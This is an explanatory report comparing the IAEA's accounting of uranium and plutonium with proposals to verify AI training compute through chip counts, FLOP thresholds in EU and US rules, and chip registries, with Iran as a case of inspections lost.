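# Counting Fissile Material and Counting AI Compute as a Basis for Safeguards

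## What nuclear inspectors count, and what AI inspectors might count

Nuclear safeguards are the measures an outside body uses to check that a country is not using its reactors or nuclear laboratories to make bombs. Much of the work is material accountancy, which means keeping and checking records of how much uranium and plutonium is present, arrives and leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nearly every country. It dates from 1957 and is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, according to *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

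AI governance researchers have asked whether a similar method could work for AI. The models behind chatbots and coding agents are trained in data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors might count those chips and the computation companies run on them, which people in the field together call "compute". Compute accounting would mean keeping and checking records of both.

### Why uranium and plutonium

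In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei, all in about a millionth of a second. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the two materials that matter in practice for a bomb. Natural uranium will not work because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction.

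Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each slightly separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The IAEA (2025) classifies uranium as high enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapon designers generally want about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel when uranium-238 captures neutrons. A country that wants it has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.

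Accountancy works on these materials because atoms do not vanish. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, a plant whose waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 must take in about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. That feed contains 1.55 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 0.90 kilograms end up in the product and 0.65 in the waste. If an inspector finds less, either a measurement is inaccurate or some uranium has gone elsewhere.

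### How the IAEA keeps the count

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five weapon states open only some of their civilian plants to the IAEA, under voluntary agreements. This limits the precedent for AI, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and the IAEA has never carried out full accounting in either country.

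The plant operator records every receipt, shipment and loss. A national authority uses these records to report to the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors then compare the reports with the records, and check the records against the material by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They also check that the plant's layout matches the design the country declared.

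Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at each visit, so they put seals on containers they have verified and leave cameras in the store. If the seal is intact and the footage shows no sign of tampering, they can still rely on last year's measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors must measure again. An intact seal also doesn't correct an error in the original measurement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that in the year to June 2025 the agency approved a double system of seals and surveillance for a dry storage site in Brazil and routine remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

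Inspection effort is deliberately uneven. For each country, analysts identify the routes by which it could obtain material for a weapon and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter routes get more inspection, as do those involving separated plutonium, high enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) gives the mission of its safeguards department as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection", since inspections do not physically prevent it.

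The IAEA's inspection system is fairly small for a worldwide one. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA's latest count, for 2024, puts over 1,300 sites under safeguards, so each gets a little over two visits a year on average. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, which is 39 percent of the agency's operational regular budget of €436.1 million and roughly €130,000 a site. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened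 across 190 states in 2024* that member states have frozen the regular budget in cash terms while the amount of material and the number of facilities keep growing.

The figure of 191 states also somewhat overstates the system's reach. By the IAEA's count of June 2025, 99 of them had protocols for countries with little or no nuclear material, which suspend many of the usual duties. Thirteen of those protocols followed an old text under which the agency can no longer draw any conclusion. An additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access so that they can also look for undeclared activity, was in force in 144 states. For 2025 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, and it was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Inspectors can count material only where they are given access,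 and the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, because Iran did not cooperate.

### Chips, operations and weights

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network text, images or other data, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are a file, which anyone with access can copy. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference.

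The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. AI chips are processors, many of them descended from graphics chips, that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in one day of running, or one chip-day. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days provide a million chip-days, or 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips could in principle do the same work in ten days. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of this computation, but answering millions of users can occupy many chips, and the same chips can be used for training or for answering users.

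*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing rules on compute. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms spread easily because they are information, but compute depends on hardware, which Sastry and colleagues claim has four useful properties.

Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power, though individual chips are much harder to detect. They call it excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas keeping people away from a published algorithm is far harder. They also note that a few firms dominate the design of chips, their fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits. Some steps in making an AI chip have only one manufacturer, compared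 with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. This concentration may not last, and Sastry and colleagues note that American export controls give other countries a reason to build their own supply chain.

The fourth property, quantifiability, needs the most care. A company can easily measure its own compute, but proving the figure to a rival is harder. They say compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", yet their own list of open research problems includes how to verify what compute somebody else has and what they do with it. An inspection to count chips might expose other secrets, and they judged that monitoring workloads was probably too intrusive between countries with the techniques of 2024.

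### Testing the compute-uranium analogy

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare nuclear technology with AI. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into low or high enriched uranium. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both chains are slow and expensive, and both can end in something useful or harmful. Sastry and colleagues suggest that inspectors might track chips from the factory to the data centre using serial numbers, tamper-proofing, visits and satellite pictures, much as they track uranium.

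Sastry and colleagues' diagram puts the chip in the place of uranium, but they correct this in a footnote. They explain that the chip is where processing happens and data is what gets processed. On that reading, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The correction is important because IAEA accountancy tracks material through the plant, and in AI that material is data, which Sastry and colleagues class among the easily shared goods that are hard to control.

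Counting machines is still useful. The number of centrifuges largely determines a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Inspectors could likewise use a count of chips to work out the most training an owner could do in a month, but not what the owner had done. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the number of installed centrifuges, and its negotiators wanted a separate cap on the stock of enriched uranium, but a data centre has no obvious stock to cap.

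Chip-hours fit better, at least on paper, as a counterpart to enrichment work. Engineers measure that work in separative work units, which combine how much uranium a plant processes with how far the plant separates it. The kilogram of 90 percent uranium above takes about 193 units. As with FLOP, one can trade machines for time, so twice as many centrifuges do the same work in half the time. Chip-hours are harder to check, however. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a plant's product and waste and calculate how much work the plant must have done, but a chip that has spent a month training a model looks the same as one that has spent the month on weather forecasts. The model's weights are little help, since file size depends on the number of weights, and two files of equal size can come from very different amounts of training.

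The remaining candidate for an AI equivalent of enriched material is a model's weights, which hold the result of the expensive training step. Unlike plutonium, however, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Bomb designs are also information, but access to them has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the material was still missing. Someone with moderate skill in machine learning who obtains a powerful model's weights avoids the large cost of training it.

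Plutonium has three properties that make it suitable for inspectors to count, and nothing AI inspectors might count has all three. It is scarce. It is conserved, so any shortfall needs an explanation. It is also dangerous in itself, because anyone who holds enough of it is past the hardest step towards a weapon.

| Item | Scarce | Conserved | Dangerous in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | Yes; it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Yes | Yes |
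| AI chip | Yes, while few firms can make it | As an object, until someone scraps it | No |
| Chip-day | Yes, as long as chips are | No; it is gone when the day ends, used or not | No |
| Weights | No; a copy costs almost nothing | No | Yes, if the model is capable enough |

The last entry is debatable, because weights do nothing without chips to run them, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Even so, a nuclear inspector who weighs plutonium is measuring the dangerous material itself, while an AI inspectorate would count chips to infer computation and then guess from that what a model can do.

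Sastry and colleagues concede other limits. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them as they do nuclear material, and inspectors cannot examine them with the instruments they use on uranium. A capable model also has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, and nuclear controls developed over decades, largely in response to crises. They therefore conclude only that the nuclear system, which North Korea evaded partly through illegal networks, is a proof of concept that institutions can govern a coveted dual-use technology worldwide.

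### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy to advise on AI. The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that they use the comparison in several ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for warnings in events such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to lock in American dominance. Still others cite proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took bold ideas seriously.

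The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" fares less well in the review. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies in it and the lack of agreement about the risks. Readers cannot judge the analogy's popularity from the 43 works, because Hatz included only those that engage with a nuclear case or theory and draw recommendations from it, and people who see no value in the comparison mostly do not write such papers.

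Hatz lists Baker, O'Keefe, and Hendrycks and colleagues among those who would base AI controls on hardware, and Baker argues that early work could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification. Cha, Chesterman, and Law and Ho doubt that anyone can monitor diffuse, fast-changing software as inspectors monitor nuclear material. The idea of hardware-based controls was still current in September 2026, when *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave the example of a treaty that caps the compute used to train new models and lets every signatory confirm that no one has exceeded the cap. The article's main precedent, though, is the nuclear test ban, whose monitoring stations detect explosions rather than account for material.

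## Choosing the unit, the amount and the deadline

Before inspectors can use a count, they have to decide how large a loss matters and how soon it must be detected. The IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members sets the goal as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. In the 1970s the agency and its advisers turned both phrases into numbers.

### How much is too much

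In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which one can no longer rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. An SQ is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent enrichment. Only the uranium-235 counts, so the total weight of uranium in an SQ depends on its enrichment. One SQ is 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 125 kilograms at 20 percent, about 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4 percent, or roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The figure for low enriched uranium is higher because a country would have to enrich it further and would lose some uranium-235 to the waste.

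The figures of 8 and 25 kilograms go back to a 1967 United Nations report, according to an early 1980s IAEA booklet on the agency's methods. They allow for the material a manufacturer unavoidably loses, so they are larger than the critical mass, the least material that can keep a chain reaction going. They don't account for the more sophisticated techniques of established weapon states. Physics sets a minimum, but choosing a figure above it takes judgement. The IAEA concedes in the same booklet that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that the choice must also depend on policy. Its staff presented the goals to the agency's board as provisional in a report for 1977, and the significant quantities (SQs) have not changed since.

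Inspectors use the SQ only to decide what their methods must be able to catch. It is not an allowance, and a country that diverts two kilograms of plutonium breaks its agreement just as it would by diverting ten. The goal at a particular site can be tighter or looser than one SQ. At a typical research reactor, inspectors who count fuel assemblies aim to notice if even one is missing, and each holds at most 400 grams of high enriched uranium. In the early 1980s, the agency accepted a goal of up to five SQs at a few large plants handling low enriched uranium, mainly because nobody could measure the uranium more precisely.

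The IAEA uses another unit, the effective kilogram, to limit how many days inspectors may spend at a plant. The unit reflects a judgement about how dangerous the material is. For plutonium it is the ordinary weight. For enriched uranium it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so ten kilograms at 90 percent count as 8.1 and ten kilograms at 5 percent count as 0.025.

### How soon inspectors must notice

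Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes the country has already built its workshops, tested its processes and finished every other component. It leaves out transport and final assembly. The agency uses the conversion time to set a detection goal, which is the longest that the sudden loss of one significant quantity should go unnoticed.

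| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

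When the IAEA first set detection times, it wanted them to be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times, meaning one to three times as long. The present goal for metal is at or just past the top of that range. A country that took plutonium metal right after an inspection could finish the weapon parts in ten days. Inspectors could then discover that the metal was missing almost three weeks later and still meet their goal.

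Taking a full inventory every seven to ten days would leave a plant no time to produce anything, because the operator has to stop the process and clean out the equipment each time, which often takes longer than that. Four inventories a year is the practical limit, and most operators would resist more than one or two. The IAEA therefore requires one a year and relies on seals, cameras and partial checks in between. It can also reduce inspections in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

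Frequent checks are meant to catch abrupt diversion, in which a country removes an SQ at once. Inspectors use the yearly balance to look for protracted diversion, in which a country removes small amounts that add up to an SQ between inventories.

### The dispute over the amounts

*Falling Behind* (Sokolski, 2008) called the IAEA's figures overly generous and said that most were more than 30 years old. Sokolski wanted the governments on the IAEA's board to make their own estimates and then revise the official ones. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the US Department of Energy already uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

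The argument is partly about money. Moore estimates that if the IAEA cut the plutonium figure from 8 to 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and he considers the agency chronically underfunded already. According to Sokolski, the separated plutonium and high enriched uranium under safeguards grew more than six-fold between 1984 and 2004, while the safeguards budget barely doubled. Because member states fund the IAEA, a vote on the SQ would also affect how much they contribute.

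When Sokolski's group showed IAEA staff the lower estimates, the staff did not dispute them. They replied that the exact amount mattered less than environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect microscopic traces of weapon-usable material. That is a good answer for plants that should have no such material, but a trace of plutonium proves nothing at a plant that handles it lawfully, so inspectors there still need an amount and a timetable.

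Sokolski doubted that any timetable would help for some plants. A small commercial enrichment plant could produce the IAEA's 25 kilograms in 18 hours to 12 days, depending on the uranium fed into it. Even if inspectors noticed at once, governments would usually have too little time to act. Plants this fast are the closest nuclear parallel to a large data centre.

### Compute thresholds in laws and treaty drafts

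The compute threshold in AI rules is a counterpart to the SQ. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and scrutinizes developers above it more closely.

The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) points out that the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without taking a new law through Parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

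In the United States, Executive Order 14110 was in effect from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP if they trained mainly on biological data (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The lower limit for biological data is the nearest thing in these rules to the effective kilogram, since it gives more weight to computation that might do more harm. The order also covered clusters with fast network links that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

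California and New York have since adopted the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, California in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 and New York in the RAISE Act, which its governor signed that December. Britain has no statutory threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers.

Some treaty drafts set lower compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, only some of which name a threshold. One, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP.

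None of these numbers was based on a measurement of danger. The EU's figure roughly separated the largest models of 2023 from the rest, and the American one was above every model publicly known when President Biden signed the order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the practical case for 10²⁶. Governments need some proxy for capability and risk, and in 2025 only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, so a threshold that high would not affect anyone else. MIRI's draft sets its threshold well below what leading companies already use, because MIRI wants to halt progress towards more capable AI.

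The thresholds may also need to change. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who give the most detailed defence of the EU's approach, recommend raising its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year.

### How a developer counts

The AI Act counts cumulative compute, meaning the compute used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release. Its examples are pre-training (the long first stage on very large amounts of data), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave developers two ways to estimate the total.

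A developer can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. It can also estimate compute from the model. Most language models are transformers. Training a transformer takes about two operations per weight to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weight, so the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission wants the estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent.

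Regulators also need rules for models built on other models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. California's law adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original run.

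Two honest developers could still arrive at different totals, because one might include the compute spent on failed runs and discarded synthetic data while the other left it out. If a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, somebody has to decide whether the large model's training counts toward the small model's total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argued in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that such ambiguities create loopholes, and that a badly drawn standard could also discourage developers from work that reduces risk. For example, a company that had to count the compute it spent on safety testing would have a reason to do less of it.

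Under any of the rules, the developer calculates its own compute total. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking reported compute. Nuclear operators also report their own figures, but IAEA inspectors can check them by weighing the containers of material.

### What the number stands for

Plutonium below its critical mass cannot sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium may be too high, but critics who want a lower figure accept the same physical limit and disagree about where to set the threshold relative to it. Computation has no such limit. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is much the same as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the second exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

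Compute correlates with danger because developers who train larger models on more data usually get more capable ones, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Both links are loose. Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with different models because one has better data or methods, and a model's general ability is only a partial guide to whether it can help somebody make a pathogen. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour thresholds but call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

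*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a broader case against thresholds made by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She calls thresholds shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk that the evidence does not support. In her view, more compute does not always bring more risk. Capability also depends on how people use a model after training, including how much computation they allow for each answer.

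Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand one of its own models, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Ansari illustrates the inference route with a hypothetical capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can reason at length or try many times. A reduction that large would take a model from above the American threshold to well below the European one.

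Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept the criticism and make more modest claims for them. Ansari regards thresholds as a useful initial screen, necessary but not sufficient, and Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to add capability tests and monitoring after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

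This is a fair reply for a law like the EU's. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some extra testing, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below it. Hooker's objection still applies to models that nobody examines because they fall below the line. It is even stronger against a treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute, because nobody tests the model at a later stage and the threshold alone determines what is banned. The SQ doesn't determine what is banned, since diverting any amount is forbidden.

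### From FLOP to chip-days

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish the total number of operations that go into a model (FLOP) from operations per second, which measure how fast a cluster can work. An inspector in a data centre can work out the cluster's speed from its chips but cannot see the total. To estimate it, the inspector also needs someone to report how long the chips ran.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. A facility with that many chips draws around 10 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

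| Training compute | H100 chip-days | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

These figures depend on how much of the chips' peak speed the developer achieves. The table is based on 40 percent of an H100's peak, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 390,000 chip-days, and at 50 percent about 230,000. The same chip can work up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, but a plain count of operations doesn't distinguish between the two. The Commission's 30 percent margin equals about 87,000 chip-days at the European threshold.

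The revoked American order had limits for both computing speed and total computation. A cluster at the speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second would contain about 100,000 H100s, based on their peak speed. Running at 40 percent of peak, it would reach the limit for total computation, 10²⁶ FLOP, in 29 days.

### A deadline for a training run

None of these laws sets a deadline for an inspector to discover a forbidden training run, but the IAEA's reasoning can provide a first estimate. The conversion time would run from when an owner diverts its chips to the forbidden run until the weights are ready. Like the IAEA, one should assume that everything else, here the data, code and staff, is already in place. For 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, the conversion time is then 29 days, about the same as the shortest estimate for plutonium in spent fuel.

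For a 29-day run, a detection time of one to three times the run's length would be one to three months, too late for inspectors to stop it. If they check every week, the run can be at most a quarter complete when they first arrive. On 100,000 chips the same run takes 2.9 days, so a daily check might find it a third complete, and a weekly check might come after it has finished and the chips have returned to lawful use. The deadline therefore has to depend on the size of the site, and at the largest sites only something close to continuous monitoring would meet it.

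Stopping a training run partway also achieves less than recovering part of an SQ. A state can't build a weapon with half the plutonium it needs, but a half-trained model already works to some extent, and its developer can save the weights and continue training elsewhere.

Another approach is to set the deadline before the run. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require an authority to approve training in advance, and Belfield notes that a threshold can trigger an audit before training starts. Inspectors would then look for any large run without approval. The EU's looser rule gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A run on 100,000 chips could begin and end in that time. The delay matters little for a law that mainly governs models on the market, but such a deadline would be useless for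 enforcing a ban on the run itself.

About 800 chips running for a year also reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a slow run is the counterpart of a protracted diversion, and to detect it an inspectorate would need a yearly total as well as frequent visits. It would also have to add up the totals of different sites. The IAEA considered the case of a country that takes less than one SQ from each of many plants, and judged it unattractive because so many operators and their staff would have to take part. A developer who rents chips from several cloud companies, however, needs no accomplices at any of them, and Ansari points out that each company's records cover only its own machines.

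## Taking the inventory and keeping it current

An inspectorate needs a list of the chips, and some confidence that the list is right, before it can add up anyone's chip-days. The IAEA has kept such lists for uranium and plutonium for decades and knows how to make a good one, but a list soon loses its value if inspectors can't get in to check it.

### How nuclear inspectors build the list

A country that brings a standard safeguards agreement into force has one to two months to send the IAEA an opening report on all its nuclear material. The agency divides each plant into material balance areas, which are zones with few enough ways in and out that staff can measure whatever crosses the boundary. After the opening report, the country normally reports any change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. When material goes abroad, the receiving country also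 reports its arrival, so the agency can compare the two figures and ask about any difference.

At the yearly inventory, the operator writes a physical inventory listing. It records the type and quantity of material, its exact location, its form (such as pellets, powder or gas) and any change since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors take the listing into the store, count the containers and choose some at random to measure. They use quick tests to tell full cans from empty ones on many containers, and slow, precise measurements on a few. The containers then stay under seal and camera surveillance until the next visit.

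The sample size depends on how many containers a country would have to tamper with to obtain one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. The country must empty at least four. If inspectors measure *n* cans, the chance that they miss all four is about (1 − *n*/1,000)⁴. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, they must measure 438 cans. If each can held only 200 grams, the country would have to empty 40 of them, and inspectors would need to measure only 56.

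A simpler formula works for a long list. If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, they find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 percent of entries false and 300 checks, the probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The length of the list hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

### What radiation adds

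Nuclear inspectors can often check the contents of a container without opening it. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a known energy, so an inspector can estimate the enrichment of the uranium in a cylinder by holding a calibrated detector against it. Plutonium emits neutrons, which a counter outside the container can detect. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, and inspectors use a special viewer from above the pond to confirm that each assembly is fuel and not a dummy.

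Customs officers at borders use fixed detectors to screen passing lorries and containers. These detect plutonium much better than highly enriched uranium, which emits so little radiation that they may miss it. Border detectors are therefore a second line of defence. Radiation measurements are more useful in a store, where inspectors can stand next to the container and measure for longer.

### Iran's missing count

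Iran shows what happens to a good inventory when inspections stop. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from Iran's own information and the plants' past operating records. If all 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 percent, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was 9,874.9 kilograms, most of it enriched to 5 percent or less.

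The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, the IAEA's director general told its board (2025). A day after that statement, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped work a second time.

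Since then the agency's inspectors have seen very little in Iran, which has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. By June 2026 the agency had received no information about the state of any of them except the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent. Inspectors went there at the start of June and, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), again on 12–15 September. They have not been inside the bombed sites since the war of June 2025.

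Satellite pictures can't replace an inventory check. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency couldn't see what the vehicles carried, so it asked to check the inventory inside. Iran replied that the complex had been attacked. The agency knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

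The position had not improved by late November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a board meeting on the 19th, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the stock for a year and a half. They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. By the meeting, seventeen months had passed, compared with the IAEA's detection goal of one month.

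If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the total with 440.9 kilograms. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, since some of the uranium may lie under rubble, but inspectors would know how much to look for. They have no such figure for centrifuges. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The agency has had no count of newly made centrifuges since, and the IAEA (2025) considers that it will not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge of their production and inventory. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they would not know how many there should be.

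The same difficulty arises with AI chips. An inspector needs factory records to notice that some are missing, because no law of physics determines how many should exist.

### A register of chips

A chip registry would list each AI chip by serial number, owner and location. The easiest place to begin is the factory, because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory packaged with these processors. An H100 contains five working stacks of this memory, so inspectors could compare the number of finished chips a maker reports with the number of memory stacks it bought, much as the IAEA compares shippers' and receivers' reports.

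The registry would also need to define what counts as one chip, because two people could otherwise count the same warehouse honestly and report totals that differ by a factor of two. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two pieces of silicon in a single package, and in 2025 the company began counting each package as two processors in some of its public figures.

A printed serial number is easy to copy, but recent chips can be identified more reliably with a secret cryptographic key. Nvidia writes one into each H100 during manufacture. When an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip can sign it with its key, and the inspector can check the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. This identifies the individual chip, whereas the radiation from a can of plutonium identifies only the material. The check works only when the chip is switched on, and inspectors have to trust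 Nvidia's list of certificates.

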